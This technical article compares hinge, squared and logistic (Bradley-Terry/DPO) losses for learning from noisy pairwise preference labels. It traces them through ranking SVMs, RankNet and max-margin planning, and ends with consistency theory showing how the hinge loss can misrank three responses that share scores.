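# Hinge and margin losses for learning from preferences in language model alignment

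## Learning from pairwise comparisons: scores, losses and noise

Hinge and margin losses are training objectives that require a model to score the better of two items above the worse one by at least a set amount. In language model alignment, which means training a model to answer the way people want, the items are two responses to the same prompt, and the training data record which one a person preferred. Most developers fit these data with the logistic loss instead, which treats each judgement as a draw from a probability model. Margin losses come from support vector machines, a type of classifier from the early 1990s, and assume no probability model. How the two approaches compare depends a good deal on how noisy the judgements are. Judgements of text are noisy, and two annotators who read the same pair of responses commonly disagree roughly a quarter of the time.

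### How a comparison becomes a score

An annotator reads a prompt and two responses and marks the one they prefer. Many interfaces also ask how much better it is. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes a five-point scale with a tie in the middle and an eight-point scale that forces a choice, and notes that developers still reduce the eight-point answer to a binary label before training. The OpenAI team that built InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model, had contractors rank between four and nine responses at once to speed up collection. A ranking of K responses contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so nine responses give 36 comparisons, but these are far from independent. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), a model trained on the pairs in shuffled order overfitted within a single pass, so the team had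 to process all pairs from a prompt together.

A reward model turns such records into one score per response. It is usually a language model with a small linear layer on top, which reads the network's final internal state and returns a single number. To fit it, developers need a rule that connects scores to choices, and the usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each response a positive strength p and assumes that an annotator prefers A to B with probability p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). Writing each strength as the exponential of a score, p = exp(r), and dividing top and bottom by exp(r(A)) gives

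P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))) = σ(r(A) − r(B)),

where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. The left-hand side is the preference probability, η: the share of annotators, or of repeated judgements, that prefer the first response of the pair. Only the difference between the scores enters, so adding the same constant to every score changes nothing.

Let the score difference u be the score of the preferred response minus the score of the other. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability of the recorded choice is σ(u). Maximum likelihood estimation finds the scores that maximize the joint probability of all the recorded choices, which is equivalent to minimizing the sum of −log σ(u) over the comparisons. Each term equals log(1 + exp(−u)), which is the logistic loss.

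### Training the policy directly

In the older recipe the reward model is only a first stage. A second stage uses reinforcement learning to train the language model itself, which the literature calls the policy, to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. A penalty keeps the policy close to a reference model, the frozen copy from which it started. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that one can skip the separate reward model. Their method, DPO, rests on a known result about the second stage. If π is the policy, π₀ the reference model and β the weight of the penalty, then the best policy for a reward r is

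π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x),

where x is the prompt, y the response, and Z(x) a normalising sum over every possible response. The sum is too expensive to estimate in practice. But solving the equation for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) + β log Z(x),

and the last term depends on the prompt alone. Subtract the reward of one response from that of the other and it cancels. What remains is β times the log-ratio difference, which is the policy-to-reference log-probability ratio of the preferred response minus the same ratio for the other response. Write h for it. Then u = βh, and the DPO loss is the logistic loss again:

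DPO loss = −log σ(βh) = log(1 + exp(−βh)).

The policy now also serves as the reward model. At the start of training the policy and the reference model are identical, so h is zero for every pair, whatever probabilities the model gives the two responses. A positive u later means that training has increased the ratio of the preferred response's probability to the other's, compared with the reference model, but the policy may be no more likely to produce the preferred response than before.

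### Three stand-ins for the ranking error

The plainest measure of success is the 0-1 ranking error, which is 1 when u is negative and 0 when u is positive. Averaged over a dataset, it is the share of pairs in the wrong order. It is useless for training by gradient descent, because its slope is zero everywhere except at the jump. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, therefore treat preference learning as ordinary binary classification, where the standard remedy is to replace the 0-1 error with a convex function of u. Three such functions account for most of the methods in use, and two of them contain a margin γ, the amount by which the loss asks the preferred response to outscore the other:

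- The logistic loss, log(1 + exp(−u)), has gradient −1 / (1 + exp(u)). DPO uses it.
- The hinge loss, max(0, γ − u), has gradient −1 while u is below γ and 0 once u is above it. It is the loss of support vector machines and, for language models, of sequence likelihood calibration.
- The squared loss, (u − γ)², has gradient 2(u − γ). Identity preference optimization uses it, with a derivation of its own.

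A negative gradient means that training pushes u up. The three losses differ most in how they treat a pair that the model already ranks correctly. The logistic loss always pushes u further up, though the push shrinks quickly, to 0.27 at u = 1 and 0.05 at u = 3. The hinge loss pushes at full strength until u reaches the margin, even though the order is already right once u passes zero. Beyond the margin, its gradient is zero and the pair no longer affects training. The squared loss pushes u back down when it exceeds the margin γ. With γ = 1, a pair at u = 3 gets a gradient of +4, which is as large as the gradient for a wrongly ordered pair at u = −1 but opposite in direction.

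When the model ranks a pair opposite to its label, the logistic and hinge gradients never exceed 1 in magnitude, while the squared gradient grows without limit as u falls. Suppose an annotator clicked the wrong button and the model, having learned from many similar pairs, puts the pair at u = −5. The logistic gradient is then −0.99, the hinge gradient −1 and the squared gradient −12. A few bad labels can therefore have a large effect on a model trained with the squared loss.

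The size of the gradient on each pair also matters in practice. In DPO, the gradient of the logistic loss weights each pair, and Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler version without this weight could make the language model degenerate. The hinge loss has a cruder weight, which is one for pairs below the margin and zero for pairs above it.

If the model can order every training pair correctly, the logistic loss has no minimum at any finite u. Tang and colleagues point out that training with it then keeps pushing the score differences towards infinity, while the hinge and squared losses stop at a finite value. They describe this as an old contrast between logistic regression and support vector machines. The unbounded growth is a problem in direct training because a larger u means a policy further from its reference model.

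### One pair with divided votes

Real annotators split, and the losses answer a split vote in different ways. Take a single pair of responses, A and B, of which a share η of annotators prefers A. Let u be the score of A minus the score of B, and let the model set u for this pair freely, without disturbing any other pair. A vote for A then costs f(u), where f is the loss. A vote for B costs f(−u), because for that annotator B is the preferred response. The average cost is

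η f(u) + (1 − η) f(−u),

and the best u is the one that makes it smallest.

| Share preferring A (η) | Best u, logistic | Best u, hinge (γ = 1) | Best u, squared (γ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.04 | 1 | 0.02 |
| 70% | 0.85 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 95% | 2.94 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 100% | infinite | 1 (or anything larger) | 1 |

In the 70% row, setting the derivative of the average logistic loss to zero gives σ(u) = 0.7, so u = log(0.7 / 0.3) ≈ 0.85. The average squared loss is 0.7(u − 1)² + 0.3(u + 1)², which simplifies to u² − 0.8u + 1 and is smallest at u = 0.4, or at 2η − 1 in general. The average hinge loss between u = −1 and u = 1 is 0.7(1 − u) + 0.3(1 + u) = 1 − 0.4u, which decreases until u = 1. Beyond that point, the votes for A contribute nothing and the votes for B contribute 0.3(1 + u), so the average rises. The minimum is therefore at u = 1, and the same holds for every η strictly between one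 half and one.

For the logistic and squared losses, the best u thus depends on how strong the preference is, so η can be recovered from it. For the hinge loss, the best u depends only on which side has the majority. It is 1 for both a 51% pair and a 95% pair, and it jumps to −1 if the vote slips from 51% to 49%. All three losses are classification-calibrated, which means that with an unrestricted model the minimiser has the sign of the majority preference. A convex loss has this property when it slopes downward at u = 0. The guarantee assumes that u can be chosen freely for each pair. A reward model must instead give each response one score for all its comparisons, and minimising the pairwise hinge loss can then produce the wrong ranking even with unlimited data.

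The slope of the hinge loss still carries some information about the strength of a preference. For a 51% pair, the average loss falls by only 0.02 for each unit of u, compared with 0.9 for a 95% pair. When two such pairs conflict in a network that shares its parameters among thousands of pairs, training will therefore favor the 95% pair. The table describes the optimum for each loss, which a trained network only approximates.

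η is almost never observed directly. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an OpenAI study in which labelers compared summaries, usually collected one label per comparison to get through more comparisons. A pair with one label looks unanimous, so nearly every pair in the data falls in the bottom row of the table, where the best logistic u is infinite. The reward model can learn that a preference is weak only by pooling similar pairs with opposite labels.

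### How often people agree

When several people judge the same pair, the usual statistic is the share of cases in which two of them choose the same response. Two annotators who each prefer A with probability η agree with probability η² + (1 − η)², so 72% agreement would correspond to η of about 83% if η were the same for every pair. In practice, η varies between pairs. A dataset in which 44% of pairs are unanimous and 56% are coin tosses also shows 72% agreement, and the hinge loss would push the model toward the full margin on most of the coin tosses, in whichever direction the votes happened to fall.

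Three more recent papers extend the range of measurements. In *TaP* (2025), which describes a method for generating preference data automatically, human annotators checked 300 samples. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people chose the more persuasive of two arguments. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared two chatbot answers to their own queries, one written with access to their personal details and one without. Three days later, ten of them judged the same pairs again with their earlier choices hidden.

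| Source | What people judged | Who is compared | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Learning to summarize from human feedback* | Summaries | Labelers with each other | 72% |
| *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* | Responses to instructions | Labelers who produced the training data | 72.6% ± 1.5 |
| *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* | Responses to instructions | Labelers who did not | 77.3% ± 1.3 |
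| *TaP* | Model responses | Annotators with each other | close to 80% |
| *STATe-of-Thoughts* | Persuasiveness of arguments | Annotators with each other | 56.0% |
| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* | Answers with and without personal details | The same person, three days apart | 68.0% |

The last figure poses the biggest problem for removing noise by choosing better annotators, because it doesn't involve disagreement between annotators. However, it comes from only 75 comparisons, and the scale allowed "about the same", so some of the 32% may have changed to a tie rather than to the opposite preference.

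Published agreement can also look much higher than this when the data have been filtered. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports a weighted kappa of 0.890 for a dataset of over 40,000 comparisons. Kappa measures agreement corrected for chance, with 1 as perfect agreement, and the weighted form counts large differences more heavily than small ones. Wang, Zeng and colleagues collected three to five judgements per pair, kept the three that agreed best, and discarded pairs on which even those three lay far apart. In the earlier *HelpSteer2* (2024), kappa for the helpfulness ratings rose from 0.465 to 0.706 after quality control and the same selection of three. A loss tested on such data is therefore exposed to much less disagreement than the annotators expressed.

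Filtering out low-confidence labels does not always help. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* reports that these labels were less useful than confident ones, but that the reward model was still more accurate with them than without. Taking the most common of three votes raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, but required three times as many labels.

### Where the noise comes from

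An agreement rate combines several things that a loss should treat differently. The simplest is the random label flip, where a comparison is recorded the wrong way round with the same probability ε for every pair. Flips at rate ε turn a true preference probability η into (1 − ε)η + ε(1 − η). If ε is 10% and 95% of people prefer A, the recorded comparisons favour A 86% of the time on average. The best logistic u drops from 2.94 to 1.82 and the best squared u from 0.9 to 0.72, while the best hinge u stays at 1. As long as ε is below one half, flips cannot overturn the majority on a free pair, so ignoring the strength of the preference is an advantage for the hinge here.

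It is hard to establish how many labels are simply wrong. *RLTHF* (2025) trained a reward model on all the human labels in two public datasets and found that the model contradicted 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF, a set of dialogue comparisons, and 20% in TL;DR, a set of summary comparisons. DPO did better with these labels reversed than with the originals, scoring 55.7 against 51.0 on HH-RLHF and 60.2 against 59.4 on TL;DR. This suggests that many of the contradicted labels were errors, but not necessarily all of them, because a reward model will also contradict annotators who sincerely held a minority preference.

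Labeling errors are more likely on close pairs, and a constant ε does not account for this. The researchers in the summarization study agreed with each other about 65% of the time on the hardest comparisons and about 80% on the easiest, and reached about 95% where they had discussed the comparison. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* found a similar pattern when people judged the same pairs again. They repeated 73.9% of the choices they had first called "much better" and 58.6% of those they had called "slightly better", though with 46 and 29 cases the difference could be chance. Bradley-Terry models this kind of error, because the probability of choosing the weaker response is σ of minus the gap between the two scores, which is close to one half for near-equal responses and tiny for very unequal ones. The logistic loss is the negative log-likelihood under this model. A hinge loss with a fixed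 γ requires the same margin on close pairs as on other pairs, even though the labels on close pairs are the least reliable.

*When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) combines a Bradley-Terry judgement with later corruption by a distracted annotator or someone who tampers with the file. The corruption rate varies from pair to pair. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) corrupts labels that mark which of two comparisons shows the stronger preference. It tests both uniform flips and flips concentrated where the two strengths are similar, and describes the second kind as more realistic.

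Annotators often disagree for reasons other than error. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined the individual votes behind two datasets and found that annotators favoured different responses on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2. They then classified the causes, allowing more than one per pair. The preferred level of detail came up in 38% and 44% of the disagreements respectively, and an ambiguous prompt in 20% and 22%. Mistakes in the responses, which annotators may miss or weigh differently, came up in 14% and 24%. If one person wants a short answer and another a long one, a preference probability near one half describes the pair correctly, and a loss that forces a full margin discards that information.

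In the table, the logistic loss does better on such pairs, as expected. But when Zhang and colleagues trained Bradley-Terry reward models with it, the models separated the two responses about as decisively when annotators were divided as when they agreed. This is partly because developers usually train on the majority vote, so a pair on which 60% of annotators preferred one response is treated as if all of them did. But the models stayed decisive even when the training data contained every individual vote, so a network may not learn weak preferences even if its loss can represent them.

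Unlike random noise, systematic bias does not average out. Lambert notes that annotators tend to favour longer answers, certain formatting, responses that flatter the reader's opinions, and responses with a good opening. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises the possibility that a rater's condition while working also shifts the labels. Some biases are easy to check for. Wang and colleagues found an average preference of −0.003 on a scale from −3 to 3, which indicates that annotators hardly favoured whichever response came first. Other biases look just like preferences. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues accept that someone who picks A in 75% of contexts may have a weak preference worth training on, but object that the same 75% can come from surface wording, presentation order, or a person with no opinion who had to answer.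 In their data, inconsistency was skewed in particular directions. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and shifted average ratings by 13.2 points, although these were ratings on a 100-point scale and not pairwise comparisons.

No function of u can undo a bias that most annotators share, because under each of the three losses the best u has the sign of the majority preference. The losses differ in how much the best u changes when the majority does. Suppose a liking for length raises the share of annotators who prefer the longer answer in a pair from 45% to 55%. The best u then goes from −0.20 to 0.20 under the logistic loss, from −0.1 to 0.1 under the squared loss, and from −1 to 1 under the hinge loss.

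## Ranking support vector machines and max-margin planning, 1999 to 2010

Researchers working on document search brought margins to preference learning. Their training labels were often grades such as "irrelevant", "partially relevant" and "relevant", which have an order but no fixed distance between them. Treating the grades as classes would discard the order, and using regression would mean assigning distances. *Support Vector Learning for Ordinal Regression* (Herbrich, Graepel and Obermayer, 1999) avoided both problems by training on pairs of documents and counting an error whenever the model ordered a pair differently from the labels.

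### Ranking as classification of differences

Suppose a feature vector x describes each item and the model scores the item as w · x, a weighted sum of its features. Item A outranks item B when w · x(A) > w · x(B), or equivalently, w · (x(A) − x(B)) > 0. A linear classifier uses the same test to assign a point to one of two classes, and here the point is the difference vector d = x(A) − x(B). The score difference u is w · d. Herbrich and colleagues proved that the number of misordered pairs equals, up to a constant factor, the number of errors this classifier makes. Any method for training a classifier can therefore also train a ranking. Werner (2020), in *A review on instance ranking problems in statistical learning*, traces the usual definition of ranking risk, the probability of misordering two random items, to Herbrich and colleagues.

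They chose a support vector machine as the classifier. Many weight vectors w may order every training pair correctly, and a support vector machine selects the one with the largest margin. Doubling w doubles every score difference, so the margin is meaningful only relative to the length of w. The usual solution is to require a score difference of at least 1 for every pair and find the shortest w that achieves it.

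Herbrich and colleagues presented their approach as an alternative to statistical methods, which assume a probability model for the labels. Theirs assumes only that the examples come independently from some fixed distribution. They also gave a bound on the probability of misordering a new pair. The bound tightens as the margin grows, but it applies only if the model orders every training pair correctly, which is unlikely with human comparisons.

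Their experiments were small. In a simulation with five ranks, random noise in the underlying scores, and at most 45 training points, the method misordered fewer pairs than a multi-class support vector machine and about as many as support vector regression. It also beat the multi-class machine on the 107 documents for a single medical query. Neither experiment compared the method with one that used a probability model.

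### Slack variables and support pairs

When comparisons conflict, no w can satisfy all of them. Finding the w that violates the fewest is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm can do it efficiently for large problems. Herbrich and colleagues, and in 2002 Joachims, in *Optimizing Search Engines using Clickthrough Data*, therefore gave each comparison a slack variable ξ, the amount by which it may fall short of the required difference, and penalised the total. In Joachims's form, the problem is to

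minimise ½‖w‖² + C Σ ξᵢ, subject to w · dᵢ ≥ 1 − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0 for every comparison i.

The constant C sets the price of a shortfall. For any given w, the smallest slack that the constraints allow is zero if uᵢ is at least 1 and 1 − uᵢ otherwise, or in one expression max(0, 1 − uᵢ). Substituting this removes the constraints and leaves

minimise ½‖w‖² + C Σ max(0, 1 − uᵢ).

This is the hinge loss with γ = 1, summed over all comparisons, plus a penalty on the length of w. *Training linear ranking SVMs in linearithmic time using red-black trees* (Airola, Pahikkala and Salakoski, 2010) writes it as an average hinge loss plus λ‖w‖², which is the same problem with λ = 1/(2CN) for N comparisons. Fixing the margin at 1 loses no generality, because requiring a difference of γ instead and measuring w in units of γ gives the original problem with C/γ in place of C. In a linear ranking support vector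 machine, a larger margin therefore has the same effect on the ranking as a smaller weight on violations.

At the minimum, the pull of the penalty towards a shorter w must balance the pull of the comparisons. This gives

w = Σ αᵢdᵢ,

where αᵢ is C for pairs with u below 1, zero for pairs with u above 1, and anything from zero to C for pairs exactly at 1. Only pairs at or inside the margin shape the solution. Removing a pair at u = 3 and training again gives the same w. The pairs with a positive α are the support vectors of the problem, or support pairs.

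The cap of C on each weight limits the influence of any single bad label. But a mislabelled pair is very likely to be a support pair, because a good model gives it a negative u. Suppose 50 of 1,000 comparisons have flipped labels and 800 of the correct ones lie beyond the margin. The flips then make up 5% of the data but 25% of the 200 pairs that determine w. With the logistic loss, the other 800 pairs would also affect w, though each only weakly.

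The all-or-nothing weights also make training faster. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of items, and Airola and colleagues note that standard solvers trained on explicit pairs scale even worse. With the hinge loss, every pair inside the margin has the same weight, so the gradient depends only on how many such pairs each item belongs to as the better item and how many as the worse one. Airola and colleagues obtain these counts from a search tree without visiting every pair, so the time for m items grows roughly as m log m. Counts would not be enough for the logistic loss, which weights each pair differently.

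The penalty on w also changes how the hinge loss treats divided votes. Without the penalty, the loss is smallest at a score difference of u = 1 for any majority. With the penalty, the best u can depend on the size of the majority. For example, suppose a pair's difference vector has a single feature equal to 1, so that u = w, and seven annotators prefer A while three prefer B. Between −1 and 1 the objective is ½u² + C(10 − 4u), which is smallest at u = 4C, or at u = 1 if C is above 0.25. For a vote of six to four, the best u is 2C, again capped at 1. With C = 0.1 the score differences are 0.4 and 0.2, which reflect how decisive the votes were, but with C = 1 both are 1.

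### Clicks as comparisons

Joachims wanted to train a search engine without paying experts to judge documents, and search logs already recorded which links users clicked. But a click does not show that a page is relevant in absolute terms. On a university search engine, three ranking methods had average click positions of 6.26, 6.18 and 6.04, even though people judged their quality to differ substantially. Joachims attributed this to users looking at only the first few links and clicking the most promising ones.

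He therefore read clicks as comparisons. He assumed that users read from the top and had passed over any link they skipped, so a clicked link counts as preferred to every unclicked link above it. In his example, a user searches for "support vector machine" and clicks on links 1, 3 and 7. This gives five comparisons: link 3 over link 2, and link 7 over links 2, 4, 5 and 6. The click on link 1 gives none.

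The comparisons are noisy, because a user may click by accident or be misled by a short description. They are also biased towards lower links. Each one places a lower link above a higher one, so a model could satisfy them all by reversing the displayed list. For every clicked link, Joachims added 50 artificial comparisons, each ranking it above another candidate chosen at random. He expected most of these to hold in an ideal ranking, and used them to stabilise training and keep the result fairly close to the original rankings.

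His first test used 112 of his own queries from October 2001. The features described a page's rank in five existing search engines, the match between the query and the page's title or address, and about 20,000 properties such as the country code in the address. As the number of training queries rose to 80, the share of violated comparisons on held-out queries fell to around 10%. The rankings from Google and MSNSearch violated substantially more. This test is slightly unfair to those two engines, because the displayed lists combined their results and each click comparison places a page above one that was displayed higher.

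The second test involved about 20 researchers and students at the University of Dortmund. Joachims trained the model on 260 of their queries, then merged its ranking with a competitor's into a single list. At any point in the list, a user had seen almost the same number of top links from each ranking and could not tell which ranking a link came from. One competitor, Toprank, listed every search engine's first result, then every engine's second result, and so on.

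| Competitor | More clicks on the learned ranking | More clicks on the competitor | Equal clicks | No clicks | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 29 | 13 | 27 | 19 | 88 |
| MSNSearch | 18 | 4 | 7 | 11 | 40 |
| Toprank | 21 | 9 | 11 | 11 | 52 |

All three differences were significant at the 95% level. The learned weights also made sense for this group, which often searched for scientific material. The largest weight, 0.60, was for similarity between the query and the page title, and pages from the research index CiteSeer received a bonus. So a few hundred queries with noisy clicks were enough to adapt a ranking to a small group with similar interests. Joachims did not train with any other loss on the same clicks, so the experiment does not show whether the hinge loss helped.

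### RankNet and the logistic loss

Three years later, a Microsoft team trained on pairs with the logistic loss. Burges, Shaked and colleagues (2005), in *Learning to Rank using Gradient Descent*, gave each pair a target probability P that the first item should rank higher. If u is the first item's score minus the second's, the cost of the pair is

−Pu + log(1 + exp(u)).

With P = 1 this is the logistic loss, and with P = 0.7 it equals the average logistic loss over a group of voters, 70% of whom prefer the first item. Burges and colleagues argued that preferences are more subjective than class labels, so each pair should have a probability, which one could measure by asking several people. The model also determines how probabilities combine. If A beats B with probability 60% and B beats C with probability 60%, then A beats C with probability 69%.

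They made two further arguments, which are less relevant to the choice between logistic and hinge. They argued that Herbrich and colleagues had made the problem harder than necessary by also learning boundaries between ranks, when users only care about the order of the results. Joachims's version also does without these boundaries. They also argued that the logistic cost should be more robust to noisy labels than a quadratic one, which is equally true of the hinge loss.

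The neural network RankNet learned from about 3.5 million pairs of documents taken from 11,336 web queries. Its rankings were scored with NDCG, which gives most weight to the top of the list and equals 1 for a perfect ranking. RankNet scored 0.488 with a hidden layer and 0.477 without one, while the best of the four other systems scored 0.460. One of those four, a large-margin method that learned from single documents, scored 0.454. None of the four was a ranking support vector machine, so the results don't separate the effect of the logistic loss from that of training on pairs.

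The experiments also made little use of the target probabilities, which Burges and colleagues set to 0 or 1 except in one test on artificial data, where tied items received 0.5. Including the ties hardly changed the accuracy, which went from 67.0% to 66.9% with 500 training items. According to *RankNet*, a later Microsoft Research retrospective, the method was the first of three generations of ranking algorithms that the company shipped for web search.

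Both approaches accept contradictory comparisons. Suppose the data contain A over B, B over C and C over A. The three score differences must add up to zero, so the total slack is at least 3. Equal scores give each comparison a slack of 1. Scores of 1 for A and 0 for B and C give slacks of 0, 1 and 2, with the same total. The hinge loss is the same for both solutions, so the penalty on w determines which is preferred, usually the one with smaller differences. The logistic loss is lowest here only when all three scores are equal.

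Total slack is also a poor count of mistakes. Every misordered pair has a slack above 1, so the total is an upper bound on the number of misordered pairs, but one pair at u = −5 adds as much as six pairs at u = 0. Training may therefore misorder several close pairs to reduce the slack on a single mislabelled pair.

### Margins that grow with the cost of a mistake

All of these methods treat a slightly worse item and a terrible one alike. Work on structured prediction, where a model outputs a whole object such as a sequence of labels or a route, led to a margin that depends on how bad the alternative is. Taskar, Guestrin and Koller, in *Max-Margin Markov Networks* (2003), extended support vector machines to such outputs, and Tsochantaridis, Joachims and colleagues (2005), in *Large Margin Methods for Structured and Interdependent Output Variables*, developed the approach further. If y is the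 correct output, f the score and Δ(z) the cost of choosing z instead, the constraint is

f(y) − f(z) ≥ Δ(z) − ξ for every alternative z.

The required margin is larger for alternatives with a larger loss Δ. Le and Smola (2008), in *Direct Optimization of Ranking Measures*, apply this to search results, where z is an entire ordering of the documents and Δ is the resulting loss of ranking quality. They also show that including Δ in the margin means that reducing the slack ξ reduces an upper bound on the loss from the model's actual choice. If the model picks the wrong output z, then f(z) is at least f(y), so f(y) − f(z) is zero or negative and ξ must be at least Δ(z).

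Each training example here has one slack variable for all its alternatives, and the alternatives' weights α add up to at most C. In Joachims's pairwise version, each comparison can have a weight of up to C. One accidental click on link 7 creates four comparisons, so their combined weight can reach 4C.

In *Maximum Margin Planning*, Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006) used cost-scaled margins to teach route planning to mobile robots. An engineer can usually draw a good route on a map, but finds it much harder to specify how many metres of road are worth one metre of grass. The method learns these trade-offs from drawn routes. In the simplest version, the cost of an alternative route is the number of map cells it visits that the engineer's route does not.

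Suppose the teacher's route P scores 5 under the current weights. Route Q enters one cell that P does not and scores 3.5, while route R enters four such cells and scores 3.

| Alternative | Cost | Score difference (u) | Shortfall with γ = 1 | Shortfall with γ equal to the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q | 1 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| R | 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

With a fixed margin of 1, both constraints hold and neither route contributes to the loss. With the cost as the margin, P must beat R by 4, and the slack is 2. A variant keeps the margin at 1 and multiplies the slack by the cost. In this example, R would add nothing to the variant's loss because P already beats R by more than 1.

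A map has too many routes for the algorithm to check each constraint separately. Ratliff and colleagues find the most violated constraint by adding each route's cost to its score and running an ordinary route planner. In the example, the adjusted scores are 5 for P, 4.5 for Q and 7 for R, so the planner returns R. The algorithm then shifts the weights towards the features of P and away from those of R, and runs the planner again. Once P scores highest even with the costs added to the other routes, only the penalty on w still changes the weights.

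The margin also excludes the useless solution of setting all weights to zero. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to recover the rewards behind a person's behaviour, and a known difficulty is that any behaviour is optimal if the reward is zero everywhere. In max-margin planning, zero weights leave P tied with R and produce a slack of 4. Ratliff and colleagues also don't assume that the teacher is following some true reward. They aim only to reproduce the teacher's choices, much as Herbrich and colleagues worked without a probability model of the labels.

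In one experiment, the planner learned to follow roads in a different part of a satellite image after training on a single route along a road, and learned to stay under cover after training on a single route through trees. In another, which used laser measurements from a helicopter, the planner's routes on new terrain often closely matched the teacher's. A classifier trained to predict the teacher's next step was right 70 to 85% of the time but produced poor routes, since a route depends on many steps in a row. Hand-labelled costs also gave worse routes. Ratliff and colleagues argue that their theoretical guarantee would be much weaker with a fixed margin and would depend on the size of the map, but they did not run the planner that way.

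Their experiments penalised the square of the slack, which makes a wrong demonstration more harmful. Suppose the teacher meant to draw R but the file records P, and the model, having learned from other maps, scores R above P by 2. The shortfall is 3 with a fixed margin of 1 and 6 with the cost of 4 as the margin. Under a linear penalty, the gradient with respect to u has magnitude 1 in both cases, but under a squared penalty it has magnitude 6 with the fixed margin and 12 with the scaled one. Recording the wrong one of two nearly identical routes does less harm, because the cost, and hence the margin, is small. Scaling therefore helps when errors are mostly between close alternatives. The same applies to later methods for language models that scale the margin by how strongly annotators preferred a response or by how much two responses differ in meaning.

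## What statistical theory found about hinge losses on noisy labels, 2003 to 2015

Slack variables let a ranking support vector machine finish training on contradictory comparisons, but they do not guarantee a good ranking. Statisticians studied this problem by assuming that a model could learn from unlimited comparisons by annotators. They call a loss consistent if the scores that minimize it would then also give the fewest ranking errors. The hinge loss is consistent for single pairs but not for rankings.

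### The slope at zero

Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe proved that, for single pairs, a convex loss f is classification-calibrated exactly when it is differentiable at zero and its derivative there is negative. Their proof appeared in a 2003 technical report, published in 2006 as *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds*.

At u = 0, the average loss η f(u) + (1 − η) f(−u) has slope (2η − 1) f′(0). This slope is negative when η is above one half and f′(0) is negative, so the average loss falls as u rises from zero. Because the average loss is convex, its minimum must lie at a positive u.

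The slope at zero is −1/2 for the logistic loss, −1 for the hinge loss and −2γ for the squared loss, so all three pass. But the hinge and squared losses pass only because γ is positive. With γ = 0, the hinge loss becomes max(0, −u), which has a kink at zero. For a vote of 70 to 30, the average loss is then 0.3u to the right of zero and −0.7u to the left, so the minimum is at u = 0, which is a tie. The same happens for any vote that is not unanimous. The hinge loss therefore needs a positive margin to learn from divided votes, although for a single pair any positive margin is enough.

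### Why the hinge hides the strength of a preference

The slopes also show why the best u under the hinge loss does not depend on the size of the majority. At the minimum of the average loss, η f′(u) = (1 − η) f′(−u), which gives

η = f′(−u) / (f′(u) + f′(−u)).

For the logistic loss, the right-hand side is σ(u), and for the squared loss it is (γ + u) / 2γ, so each value of u corresponds to one η. For the hinge loss, the right-hand side is one half when u lies between −γ and γ, because both slopes are −1 there. It is 1 when u is greater than γ, because f′(u) is zero. Every η between one half and 1 corresponds to the single point u = γ, where the hinge has its kink and its slope can take any value from −1 to 0.

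Bartlett and Tewari, in *Sparseness vs Estimating Conditional Probabilities* (2007), connected this to the fact that a support vector machine's solution usually depends on only a small part of its data. Suppose 90 annotators prefer A and ten prefer B. At u = γ, each of the ten votes for B has full weight in the gradient, and ten votes for A are enough to balance them, so the other 80 can have zero weight. Under the logistic loss, all 100 votes contribute to the gradient.

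Squaring the hinge, to give max(0, γ − u)², removes the kink. The formula then gives (γ + u) / 2γ again, so the loss recovers η. But a pair now drops out of training only if the vote on it is unanimous. Noisy data contain few such pairs, so a loss that recovers η must keep nearly all pairs in training.

### Three responses that share scores

Calibration does not guarantee the right order once pairs share scores. Among three responses, any two score differences determine the third.

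Suppose annotators judge three pairs equally often. They prefer A to B 55% of the time, B to C 60% of the time, and A to C 64.7% of the time. These figures fit the Bradley-Terry model exactly, because multiplying the odds for A over B (55/45 ≈ 1.22) by the odds for B over C (60/40 = 1.5) gives odds of 1.83 for A over C, or 64.7%. The correct ranking is A, B, C.

Let x be the score of A minus the score of B, and y the score of B minus the score of C. With γ = 1, and as long as all three differences lie between −1 and 1, the average hinge losses of the three pairs are 1 − 0.1x, 1 − 0.2y and 1 − 0.294(x + y). Their sum is

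3 − 0.394x − 0.494y.

Increasing either gap lowers the total, and increasing y lowers it faster. But this range requires x + y to be at most 1, so the best choice inside it is x = 0 and y = 1. Beyond the range, raising x while y stays at 1 lowers the total by 0.1 per unit on the pair A and B but adds 0.353 per unit on the pair A and C, which is already at its margin. Raising y above 1 adds 0.4 per unit on B and C and 0.353 per unit on A and C. Because the total is convex, no solution further away is better.

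| Scores of A, B, C | Loss on A and B | Loss on B and C | Loss on A and C | Total hinge loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0 | 1.000 | 0.800 | 0.706 | 2.506 |
| 1, 0.5, 0 | 0.950 | 0.900 | 0.706 | 2.556 |
| 0.61, 0.41, 0 (Bradley-Terry) | 0.980 | 0.919 | 0.822 | 2.721 |
| 2, 1, 0 | 0.900 | 0.800 | 1.059 | 2.759 |

The hinge loss is lowest when A and B have equal scores and C scores 1 lower. Minimizing it therefore doesn't recover the preference for A over B, even with unlimited data and no restriction on the scores. Changing γ only rescales the solution.

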